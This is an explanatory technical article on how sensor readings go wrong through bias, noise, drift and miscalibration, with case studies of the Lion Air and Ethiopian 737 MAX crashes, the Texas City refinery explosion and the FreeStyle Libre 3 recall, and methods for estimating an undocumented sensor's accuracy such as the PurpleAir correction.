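# Handling noisy, miscalibrated and unverified sensor data in safety-critical AI systems

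## What a sensor reading is and how it goes wrong

A sensor reading is a number that represents a physical quantity, such as a distance, a temperature or the glucose level in a patient's blood. Safety-critical systems, whose mistakes can injure or kill people, act on these readings continuously. For example, a car brakes based on a distance, an insulin pump sets a dose based on a glucose level, and a chemical plant opens a relief valve based on a pressure. In more and more of these systems, the reading is processed by a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples rather than hand-written rules, before the system acts. Every reading contains some error, and engineers need to know how much and what kind, because the remedy for one kind often does nothing for another. Most of the theory was developed in metrology (the science of measurement) and control engineering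 before learned models came into use, and most of it applies to any program that uses sensor readings.

### From the world to a number

A car's lidar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead by sending out a laser pulse and timing how long part of it takes to bounce back. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond and the pulse covers the distance twice, so it returns from a bumper 60 m away after about 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. The measurement can also go wrong before the light gets back to the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in cameras, lidars and radars, lists fog that scatters the pulse, wet asphalt that absorbs it and dark materials that reflect too little of it.

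Inside the lidar, a transducer called a photodetector turns the returning light into an electrical signal. As the photodetector ages, it loses sensitivity or adds noise, and false points appear in the data. An ageing laser diode shortens the lidar's range. Electronics then convert the signal to a number, and when the timing circuits degrade, the lidar drops frames or stops producing output. Next, software corrects the raw number, using stored parameters to convert it to metres and place the point relative to the car. If a knock has turned the lidar by one degree, a point 60 m ahead appears about a metre to the side of its true position.

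The sensor's firmware stamps the measurement with a time, and a network carries it to the main computer. Packets get lost or arrive out of order, and a crashed device driver can stop the data entirely. Late data can matter as much as missing data. The fault-injection software that accompanies Possenti and colleagues' review delays lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 3 to 24 m. Finally, the receiving program has to interpret the number the same way the sender does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a software module that assumes Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit, where the input is wrong even if every component is working properly.

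### Scale error, bias and noise

Engineers compress much of this chain into one line:

z = a·x + b + e

Here x is the true quantity and z is the reading. In a perfect sensor, the scale error a, or gain, is 1 and the bias b, a constant offset, is 0. The noise e varies randomly from reading to reading and averages zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation σ, and σ² is the error variance. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (Barcelo-Ordinas, Doudou and colleagues, 2019) uses this form for cheap networked sensors. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) uses a similar form for drones, in which a healthy sensor has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, and each fault changes one of those values.

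A check at a single point can miss a miscalibrated sensor. A thermometer with a = 1.05 and b = −1 reads exactly 20 °C in a bath at 20 °C, but 41 °C in a bath at 40 °C. Determining both a and b takes at least two reference points. The values of a and b do not hold everywhere. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues describe an ozone sensor whose output also depends on temperature and humidity, so a formula fitted in one place can produce large errors in another.

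The difference between noise and bias matters most when a system averages readings, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a thermometer in a tank at a steady 20 °C has noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C and a bias of 1.5 °C. A single reading is typically off by √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 °C. If the random errors in 100 readings are independent, their variances add up to 100 × 4 = 400, so the sum has a standard deviation of 20 °C and the average has one of 0.2 °C. But every reading contains the same 1.5 °C bias, so the average does too. Its typical error is 1.51 °C, and averaging 10,000 readings would only reduce that to 1.50 °C.

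The averaged value stays near 21.5 °C, so it looks accurate, but it is more than seven of its own standard deviations from the true temperature. Averaging 100 readings also takes ten seconds at ten readings a second, and the tank's temperature may have changed by then.

### Faults that the equation leaves out

With fixed values of a, b and σ, the equation describes a sensor in a steady state. Real sensors can also change or stop working, and their data can be lost between the instrument and the software.

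| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | a or b changes slowly | A pressure gauge that read true in January reads 3% high in December |
| Saturation | The output no longer follows the quantity beyond the sensor's range | A thermometer with a ceiling of 150 °C shows 150 °C in a 400 °C fire |
| Stuck value | The output repeats one number while the quantity moves | A fuel gauge shows 62% for a whole flight |
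| Dropout | Readings go missing | A heart monitor sends nothing for 20 seconds |
| Delay | A correct reading arrives late | A radar gives a cyclist's position of half a second ago |
| Misalignment | The sensor points somewhere other than the software assumes | A camera looks two degrees too far left after a windscreen repair |

Several of these faults can pass for ordinary data. *Tureis* (2026) formally defines stuck-at faults in smart-home sensors so that the stuck value may lie inside the normal operating range, where a simple limit check will not find it. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) models saturation in bridge vibration sensors as an output that keeps changing beyond the range but with the wrong slope, rather than as a flat line. If software fills a gap with zero or the last good value, the dropout reaches the downstream model as a plausible reading.

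Drift is hard to detect at first because the error starts small. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) simulated a drift of 2.5 °C over two days in a building's temperature sensor. A standard statistical monitor flagged only 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples, and its alarm did not stay on until about the 900th. Some data sheets specify a limit on drift. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues cite one for electrochemical gas sensors that limits the change in gain to 5% a year, so after the first year a true concentration of 100 units could read anywhere from 95 to 105, before noise.

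### Where faults come from

Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar faults into five groups by root cause. These include hardware faults, which are physical damage and wear, such as dead pixels or a weakening radar amplifier. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, such as glare, mud on the window, light from another car's lidar, or radar echoes that bounce off a wall and produce a ghost vehicle. Calibration faults are wrong or outdated parameters, such as a focal length or mounting angle. Vibration and age shift these parameters gradually, while a shock or a repair shifts them all at once. Software faults arise in the sensor's own firmware and exclude errors made by the AI model downstream.

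The remaining group covers combinations of faults. For example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light in ways that neither the crack nor the moisture would alone. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by pairing single faults from the other groups, so the list contains plausible hypotheses, not observed breakdowns. The groups also overlap a little. Heat can bend a radar's housing, which counts as hardware, or shift its stored parameters, which counts as sensor calibration.

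ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. A fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. If a lidar's seal gives way and lets moisture in, that is a fault. If the lidar then measures 65 m when the true distance is 60 m, that is an error, and if the car brakes too late as a result, that is a failure. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated mobility, adds that a subsystem's error state can be a fault for the system above it, so the lidar's wrong distance is a fault for the braking system. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software maker's manual, also counts a reduced ability to perform a function as a failure.

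ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not cover fog. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but still cannot handle the situation. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both malfunctions and conditions such as fog, because both corrupt the perception system's input.

### Two senses of calibration

Metrologists and machine-learning researchers use the word calibration for different things. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines it as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, including the uncertainty of both. The second uses that relation to get a measurement result from a new reading. This is sensor calibration, and in the equation above it means finding a and b and correcting for them.

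Probability calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a pedestrian detector assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 detections and about 900 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A system can have good sensor calibration without good probability calibration, or the reverse. A detector can be overconfident even when its camera is accurate, and one that was well calibrated in testing can go badly wrong once the camera has shifted on its mount.

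### Four conditions that need different treatment

When someone has measured σ and found that a and b are close to their ideal values, the only problem is noise of a known size. The system can average readings or give the sensor less weight than a less noisy one.

Miscalibration is known when someone has measured a and b and found that they differ from their ideal values. Software can then correct a reading z by computing (z − b)/a. For the thermometer above, a reading of 41 °C becomes (41 + 1)/1.05 = 40 °C, which is correct. The correction does not remove the noise, and it works only as long as a and b keep their values.

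An unverified source is harder to handle. Nobody in the system has compared it with a reference instrument, so a, b and σ are all unknown, whatever the manufacturer claims. Such sources are common. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues note that manufacturers sell many low-cost sensors with generic data-sheet parameters and none for the individual device. They also describe a deployment in which light sensors, set up to the manufacturer's specification, performed worse than researchers had hoped when compared with a reference in a controlled chamber. Averaging can't be relied on here because the bias may be large, and there are no measured parameters to correct it with. The first step is to measure the sensor's accuracy.

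An attacker can deliberately falsify a reading, for example by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal that looks genuine. Because the attacker chooses the error, it need not average out to zero, and the attacker can keep it small enough to pass a check. A record of agreeing with a reference instrument offers little protection, because the sensor may be measuring the false signal accurately.

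### An unusual world or a broken sensor

A neural network that estimates distance from camera images has learned a mapping from pixel values to distances. It receives only z, not x or the separate values of a, b and e. Dusk and a dirty lens can both produce a dim image, and ordinary training does not specifically train the network to tell these causes apart, because it rewards only correct distances.

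Machine learning terms also tend to merge sensor faults with changes in the environment. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* counts the move from day to night as covariate shift, along with blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and mixed-up temperature units. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) adds hardware defects such as shifted pixels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists changed backgrounds, changed sensor characteristics and adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations that an attacker designs to mislead a model. Yet the remedies for sensor faults and environmental changes have little in common. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) recommends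 replacing a degraded sensor, and gathering new data and retraining if the environment is new.

A biased sensor changes the relation between the input and the right answer. If a range sensor reads 5 m too long, a reading of 60 m means the true distance is 55 m. A monitor that searches for unfamiliar inputs will miss this error because the reading still looks familiar.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that a test on a single stream of readings cannot always distinguish a real change from a gauge fault. Whether the level in a tank rises by 5 cm or the gauge acquires a 5 cm bias, the readings equal the old values plus 5 cm plus the same noise. The two streams have identical probability distributions, so no test on the stream alone can separate them better than chance. The proof assumes nothing about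 how the test works, so it covers neural networks of any size. Training could teach a network that real changes are more common than gauge faults, but the network would then classify every such shift as a real change.

Information from outside the stream helps distinguish instrument faults from real changes. If the pump can raise the level by only a millimetre per reading, a jump of 5 cm between two readings must come from the instrument. This check misses a slow drift, which stays within any such limit. In Klymenko's benchmark of simulated faults, conventional detectors that saw one channel attributed 2 of the 207 drifts they detected to the instrument and classified 176 as real changes. With a second channel that measured the rate of change independently, the number attributed to the instrument rose to 198 of 213. These results come from Klymenko's own simulation, in which the second channel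 was immune to the faults, so performance in a real plant would probably be worse. The near-total failure with one channel, however, is expected from the proof.

A camera frame gives a learned model far more information than a single number does. A crack stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past, and a network could learn to recognise that from examples. However, Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather and largely underrepresent hardware, firmware and sensor-calibration faults. Some faults would be hard to detect even with better data. An unbalanced lidar scanner in fog produces shifting blind spots that resemble the normal variation of a scene, and a camera that has turned half a degree on its mount still produces a sharp, well-lit picture that looks entirely ordinary.

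## Accidents that began with a trusted wrong reading

Wrong readings that looked ordinary contributed to a refinery explosion in 2005 and an air crash in 2018. In 2025, they led a manufacturer to recall about three million glucose sensors in the United States. Each time, a second source could have contradicted the reading. Sensors will always fail occasionally, so what kept people and machines from using the second source matters as much as the sensor faults.

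### Lion Air 610

A wing stalls and loses lift when it meets the air at too large an angle, called the angle of attack. Airliners measure this angle with small vanes that line up with the airflow, and the Boeing 737 MAX has one on each side of its nose. The MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high. MCAS took the angle from only one of the two vanes.

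On 26 October 2018, during a Lion Air flight from China to Indonesia, warning flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display. According to Bellamy (2019), this led the airline to replace the suspect angle-of-attack sensor with one that a Florida firm, Xtra Aerospace, had repaired. The replacement had a bias of 21 degrees. AviTrader, citing the findings of KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, reported that Xtra had calibrated it without the recommended equipment. AVweb's *FAA Revokes Xtra Aerospace's Repair Certificate* notes that the investigators also found no records to show that anyone had calibrated the sensor properly. The replacement was therefore unverified in the sense used earlier.

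Such a vane still follows the nose up and down, but it reports a true angle of 5 degrees as 26. On the first flight with the new sensor, on 28 October, the left and right vanes differed by about 21 degrees, MCAS activated and the pilots almost lost control before landing safely. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the fault stayed in place because the defect entry they left for the mechanics was incomplete. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported that the investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and that they found 31 pages missing from its October maintenance logs.

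The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS treated the false angle as an approaching stall and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

The right-hand vane disagreed with the left one throughout, but MCAS did not compare them. The MAX had an alert to warn pilots of such a disagreement, but the House Transportation Committee found in its report on the aircraft that the alert was not working. The committee also identified at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. The only remaining safeguard was the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing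 had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, although nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Boeing never considered repeated MCAS activations in its simulator tests.

The bad sensor was only part of the explanation. KNKT's investigators named nine contributing factors, including the crew's communication and manual control, and the alerts and distractions in the cockpit. One investigator quoted by AviTrader thought that removing any one of the nine might have prevented the accident.

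### Ethiopian 302 and the redesign

In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after its left angle-of-attack sensor failed in flight and set off MCAS. The likely fault was different from that in the first crash. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, concluded that a bird weighing at least 226 grams had snapped off the vane at about 170 knots. Fear of Landing's blog post *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* describes wind-tunnel tests in which Collins reproduced the near-instantaneous jump in the recorded angle. The Ethiopian investigators confirmed the sensor failure but did not comment on Collins's analysis because they had not attended the tests. Collins maintained that it had repeatedly invited them.

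If the bird-strike account is right, the two crashes began with different kinds of sensor fault. A rule that rejects impossibly fast changes could have caught the jump on the Ethiopian aircraft, but would have missed Lion Air's steady 21-degree error. Comparing the left and right vanes' readings would have exposed both faults.

In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous angle, and always stays within a limit that pilots can override with the control column. These changes correspond to the first two safety issues in FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review: the use of a single sensor and the repeated activation of MCAS after it reset.

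With two sensors, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which one, so the software can only switch the function off. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. It is less acceptable for a function they depend on, as Air France 447 showed in 2009. Two sensors can also agree on a wrong value, and comparing them then won't detect the error. The single activation and the override limit still protect the aircraft in that case, because they restrict MCAS regardless of its sensor readings.

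### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, until it overflowed. Throughout, the level indicator in the control room showed the bottom of the tower nearly full and the liquid level slowly falling. These figures come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

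| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading stood for | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night shift's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level transmitter covered only 1.5 m near the bottom of the tower. It weighed a body that hung in the liquid. As the level rose, buoyancy made the body seem lighter, by an amount that also depended on the liquid's density. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the reading depended only on density, however much higher the level rose.

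CSB tested the transmitter after the accident and calculated that it would read 100% when fully submerged in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The liquid in the tower had a specific gravity of 0.67 when cold, but only about 0.55 at 300 °F (149 °C), its temperature by the time it overflowed. Buoyancy is proportional to density, so the reading for the hot liquid should be 0.55/0.705, or 78%, which is the value the operator's display showed at 1:04 p.m. Once the transmitter was submerged, its reading no longer depended on the liquid's level, and it fell because the furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense.

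Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different liquid. Technicians did not normally receive the sheets anyway, because an engineer kept them in his office. If the transmitter had been calibrated for the right density, it would have stayed at about 100% when submerged and hot. Its range ended below 3 m, so it still could not have shown a level of 48 m, but a reading stuck at the top of the scale is harder to mistake for a falling level.

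The operator found the reading plausible because the level had typically dropped in earlier start-ups as liquid moved into the surrounding equipment, and he expected it to fall as the tower warmed up. A high-level alarm independent of the transmitter was also silent. He took this as confirmation, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed the alarm. It should have sounded during the night, when the level in the tower passed 2.4 m. Operators did not know the alarm's set point, so nobody noticed that a reading of 99% was inconsistent with a silent alarm.

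A silent alarm is strong evidence of a safe level only if the alarm is likely to work. If it sounds with probability p when the tower is too full, and never sounds otherwise, silence multiplies the odds that the level is safe by 1/(1 − p). That factor is 100 for an alarm that works 99% of the time and 2 for one that works half the time. For a dead alarm it is 1, so silence provides no information. Plant records contained several reports of this alarm malfunctioning in the two years before the accident.

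The flow readings were the best evidence that the level transmitter was wrong. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also wrong, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even by these figures, though, the tower was gaining (20,000 − 4,100)/24, or about 660 barrels (105 cubic metres), an hour. A falling level reading under those conditions ought to raise suspicion. The control system displayed inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate the difference.

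Other checks were missing or ambiguous. A sight glass on the tower would have shown the level directly, but it had been too dirty to see through for years. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the gas above it, and the crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups. When the operator finally began to drain the tower, shortly before 1 p.m., the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid flowing in. The contents expanded, and the level kept rising even though the amount in the tower had started to fall.

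Operators had reported before the start-up that the transmitter gave inaccurate readings and needed calibration. Supervisors postponed the repair because the schedule left too little time, and on the day before the explosion a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms for the same reason. An earlier safety review had relied on this transmitter and its alarm to conclude that overfilling was not a credible scenario. The instruments were thus used to justify leaving out other protection, and the tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level. Yet the plant did not classify the instruments as safety-critical, and CSB found no maintenance record for the transmitter in the previous five years.

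The CSB put the underlying blame on BP's organisation, including budget cuts, thin staffing and fatigue. The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. But misread tower levels are also a familiar problem in the industry. Henry Kister, a distillation specialist, reviewed 900 tower malfunctions and found that they started most often in the base of the tower, and that half of the base malfunctions involved a high liquid level. He considered faulty level measurement and control the primary causes of such events. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, BP overfilled another tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, after a newly installed level transmitter failed.

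### FreeStyle Libre 3

A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor that a person with diabetes wears on the skin, and it sends glucose readings to a phone, a reader or an insulin-delivery device. In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott warned customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors, saying internal testing had shown that some could give incorrect low readings. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reported that about 3 million affected sensors had been distributed in the United States and that Abbott attributed the fault to a manufacturing issue.

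A falsely low glucose reading can lead the wearer to eat unneeded carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin, and both raise a glucose level that may already be too high. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) first alert listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" that Abbott had reported as of 14 November 2025. By 7 January 2026 the count had reached 860 serious injuries, with deaths still at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, last updated on 4 February 2026. That update also placed the recall in Class I, the most serious type. About 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths reported by early December had occurred in the United States, according to Abbott figures in HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*.

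These counts do not show how many people the sensors harmed. People with diabetes can have dangerous glucose levels for other reasons, and the notices do not include the number of injuries traced to a wrong reading. Publicity about the recall may also have raised the counts by prompting more reports. The counts could also be too low, since patients who never learned that their sensor was wrong would have had no reason to report it. There is good evidence that some sensors read low and that acting on such readings can injure or kill.

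Wearers can check the sensor independently with a blood glucose meter, which tests a drop of blood. The FDA advises patients to do this when sensor readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. But these monitors are meant to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions, so wearers have little reason to test their blood until something feels wrong. The device's instructions also recommend looking at trends and several readings in sequence, but a sensor that always reads low will still produce consistent readings and a believable trend.

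An automatic dosing algorithm would make a steady sensor error harder to see. Suppose a controller adjusts insulin to hold the reading at 110 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and the sensor reads 100 mg/dL too low. If the controller succeeds, the display shows 110 while the patient's true glucose is 210. A controller that holds the reading z = x + b at a target T, where x is the true value and b is the sensor error, holds x at T − b, so the better it works, the more normal the display looks. A high-glucose alarm that used the same reading would also stay silent. The notices mention connected insulin-delivery devices but do not report how many of the injured people used automated dosing, so this example illustrates a hazard and is not a finding about the recall.

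### How the errors got through

In all these cases a second source existed, but nothing ensured that it was used in the decision. The right-hand vane was working, but MCAS was not programmed to read it. The refinery measured its inflow but displayed it on another screen. Many wearers could have tested their blood, but would have done so only if they suspected the reading was wrong. Adding a sensor therefore helps little unless someone also decides what the system will do when the sources disagree.

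The people in charge were poorly placed to act as that second source. The Texas City operator and the glucose patients saw the same wrong number the equipment produced. The Lion Air pilots could observe how the aircraft behaved, but they also had to deal with cockpit alerts and did not know what was moving the nose. Human supervisors can provide an independent check only if they have independent information and enough time to use it.

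There was also little to limit the effects of the wrong readings. MCAS could keep repeating its command, and no interlock stopped the refinery's pumps from continuing to fill the tower. A limit on either would have reduced the damage even if nobody had diagnosed the sensor. People investigated these cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often a trusted wrong reading does no harm.

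In the air crashes, MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, and at Texas City people worked the valves, so neither case involved a learned model. The Libre fault lay in the sensor itself. Some of the lessons still apply to learned models. Klymenko's proof about single streams suggests that a neural network that received only the left vane's reading would have been no better than MCAS at telling a 21-degree bias from an angle that really was steep. Limits on authority also apply, because they act on a system's output however it was computed.

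Training on past operation may not teach a model to catch a wrong reading. The Texas City operator had learned from earlier start-ups that the level falls as the tower heats up, and a model trained on the logs of those start-ups could easily learn the same thing. If the model also received the flows into and out of the tower, it might learn to estimate the level from them and detect the conflict with the transmitter's reading, which the operator's display made difficult. But it might equally learn to rely on the transmitter, which had presumably been adequate on most days. An engineer could find MCAS's dependence on a single vane by reading the design. If a neural network takes in both vanes, the design shows only that the second reading is available, and engineers have to corrupt one input and watch the output to find out whether the network uses the other.

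## Finding out how accurate an undocumented sensor is

The repaired vane on the Lion Air aircraft worked, but investigators found no record that anyone had calibrated it properly. Engineers who receive such a device, or readings from a device they have never seen, need to know how large its bias could be and how much noise it adds. If no document gives both, they can compare the sensor with a reference instrument or, if there is none, with other imperfect sensors.

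### What a usable specification contains

The table shows a complete specification for an imaginary thermometer in a tank.

| Item | Example | Why the user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −20 to 150 °C | To recognise saturation |
| Resolution | 0.1 °C | To know the smallest change that will show |
| Bias | Within ±0.5 °C after calibration | To bound the error that averaging leaves behind |
| Noise | Standard deviation 0.2 °C | To decide how many readings to average |
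| Drift | At most 0.1 °C a year | To decide when to recalibrate |
| Delay | 8 seconds | To match a reading to the right moment |
| Operating conditions | Humidity of 10–90%, no strong vibration | To know where the other figures apply |
| Calibration | 3 March 2026, with a traceable reference | To judge how far to believe the other figures |

Traceability means an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with its own stated uncertainty, from the sensor back to a national or international standard.

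Many data sheets give only a phrase such as "accuracy ±0.5 °C", which is ambiguous. Roughly one reading in three has a larger error if 0.5 °C is a standard deviation, but none does if it is a limit. JCGM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* removes the ambiguity by converting every source of error to a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. For noise, this is calculated from repeated readings. When only a limit is known, the usual method treats all values within it as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of the limit divided by √3.

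Two years after its calibration, the thermometer in the table has a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 °C from bias, 0.2 °C from noise and 0.2/√3 = 0.12 °C from drift. The 0.1 °C resolution adds only 0.03 °C. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, which is 0.37 °C. Doubling that gives an interval with about 95% coverage, so the user can write a reading as 20.0 ± 0.7 °C. Averaging 100 readings narrows the interval only to ± 0.6 °C, because most of the uncertainty comes from the bias.

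### Specifications that travel with the data

IEEE 1451, a family of standards for networked sensors, defines an electronic data sheet from which software can read these figures. The manufacturer can store it on a small memory chip in the sensor or its connector. In one version of the standard, the first 64 bits identify the manufacturer, model, version and serial number. Further fields can hold the range, the sensitivity, the calibration date and how long the calibration is valid. When a technician swaps a sensor, the receiving software can load the new sensor's parameters instead of continuing to use the old ones. However, the chip doesn't record later damage, so its figures may be wrong if someone has dropped the sensor since it was calibrated.

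Aircraft using ADS-B work out their own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcast it to controllers and other aircraft, with codes for the quality of each position. An accuracy code of 8, the minimum under US rules, means that the true position is within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) of the reported one 95% of the time. Two other codes cover rarer, larger errors. At their US minimum values, the chance that the true position is more than 0.2 nautical miles (370 m) away without a warning is at most one in ten million per flight hour. The 370 m limit matters more for collision avoidance, because one position in 20 can be off by more than 93 m.

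The aircraft's own equipment produces these codes, and a receiver cannot confirm them from the message alone. A navigation receiver that has locked onto a spoofed satellite signal may calculate a small error around a false position and broadcast both. Likewise, a data sheet or calibration certificate gives only a starting value for the sensor's error, which still has to be tested by comparison.

Even a laboratory that calibrates its instruments carefully may not record their uncertainties in a form that software can read. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) examined the data systems of GlueX, a nuclear-physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. GlueX had a database of calibration constants but no curated set of uncertainties. Detector experts knew the uncertainties from experience, published them in papers or wrote them into simulation code. Of the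 database's 682 types of table, 43 had names suggesting detector resolution or efficiency, and most of those were used only in the simulation.

According to one published figure, GlueX measures a photon's energy with a resolution of 5–6% divided by √E, where E is the energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), or 2.5–3% at 4 GeV. A program would have to extract this formula from the text of a paper. It might extract an outdated one, because some published figures describe a detector that the laboratory has since upgraded, and papers rarely state which runs their figures apply to. Panta and colleagues point out that an automated analysis, unlike a human analyst, cannot ask an expert. They recommend storing each uncertainty in the calibration database with the runs and software version it applies to, but nobody had yet done this when they wrote. Their assessment covers one laboratory and rests largely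 on their own judgement.

### Comparison with a reference instrument

Co-location means running a sensor next to a reference instrument, so that both measure the same thing, and comparing their readings over a range of conditions. A line fitted through the paired readings gives the scale error a and the bias b. The scatter around the line gives the sensor's noise combined with any noise in the reference.

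PurpleAir sensors are a well-documented case. They cost about $250 and estimate PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in a cubic metre of air, from the laser light that the particles scatter. The maker of the laser units calibrates them with air from several Chinese cities, and thousands of owners elsewhere publish their readings online. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data collected*, compared 50 of these sensors with official monitors at 39 sites in 16 US states, using almost 12,000 daily averages. In most of the country the uncorrected sensors read about 40% too high. The correction that they derived, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies on its public smoke map, is:

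PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75

PA is the sensor's reading in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), and RH is the relative humidity, which the device also measures, in per cent. The formula includes humidity because the sensors overestimate more in damp air. For a daily reading of 60 µg/m³ at 50% humidity, the formula gives 31.4 − 4.3 + 5.75 = 32.9 µg/m³. This correction changes the day's rating on the US air-quality scale from "unhealthy" to "moderate".

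Correction reduced the root-mean-square error, the typical size of the error including bias, from 8 to 3 µg/m³. The remaining error was about a third of the average concentration, which was 9 µg/m³. To check whether the formula would work in new places, the researchers repeatedly left out one state, fitted the formula to the others and tested it on the state left out. The corrected readings fell in the right air-quality category 91% of the time. More complicated formulas with temperature and dew point fitted the original data slightly better but did no better in the states left out.

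A single formula works for thousands of PurpleAir devices only because devices of the same model behave alike. Each device contains two identical laser units, and the researchers discarded a daily average if the two differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and by more than 61%. This removed 2.1% of the data, including days when one laser unit read zero. The check can't detect the 40% overestimate, because both laser units share it. The formula also shouldn't be applied to a device that has failed completely, because at 30% humidity it converts a reading of zero to 3.2 µg/m³, which looks like clean air.

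The official monitors also had errors. Barkjohn and colleagues found assessments of 24 continuous monitors, ten of which read more than 10%, and up to 30%, higher than the standard filter method. When the researchers used only filter measurements, the factor fell from 0.524 to 0.492. Co-location therefore gives a sensor's error relative to a particular reference, and the result can be no more accurate than that reference.

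The sensors' metadata also contained errors. PurpleAir publishes two versions of each reading, one of which is 50% higher at high concentrations, and for a time it swapped their labels. When the version that the formula requires is 150 µg/m³, the other is 100. At 50% humidity, using the wrong version gives a result of 54 µg/m³ instead of 80. Owners also enter their sensors' locations, and some had moved a sensor or taken it indoors without updating the map, so the researchers used only sensors whose location an air-monitoring agency had confirmed.

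### Where a correction stops working

When Barkjohn and colleagues applied a PurpleAir formula developed for Salt Lake City to their national data, it overestimated PM2.5 by an average of 4 µg/m³, or 51%. *Improvement of Surface PM2.5 Diurnal Variation Simulations in East Africa* describes PurpleAir sensors in Addis Ababa whose raw readings had a typical error of 12.5 µg/m³. Scientists fitted new coefficients for these sensors at two local sites.

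The range of concentrations matters as much as the place. Few of the original measurements came from heavy smoke, and at extreme concentrations the sensor's response is no longer linear. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues, 2022) kept the original formula up to 300 µg/m³ and switched to a curve above 400. With this extension, 12 of 13 sensors in ordinary air met the EPA's performance targets, but only 5 of 15 did at smoke-affected sites, where people most needed them.

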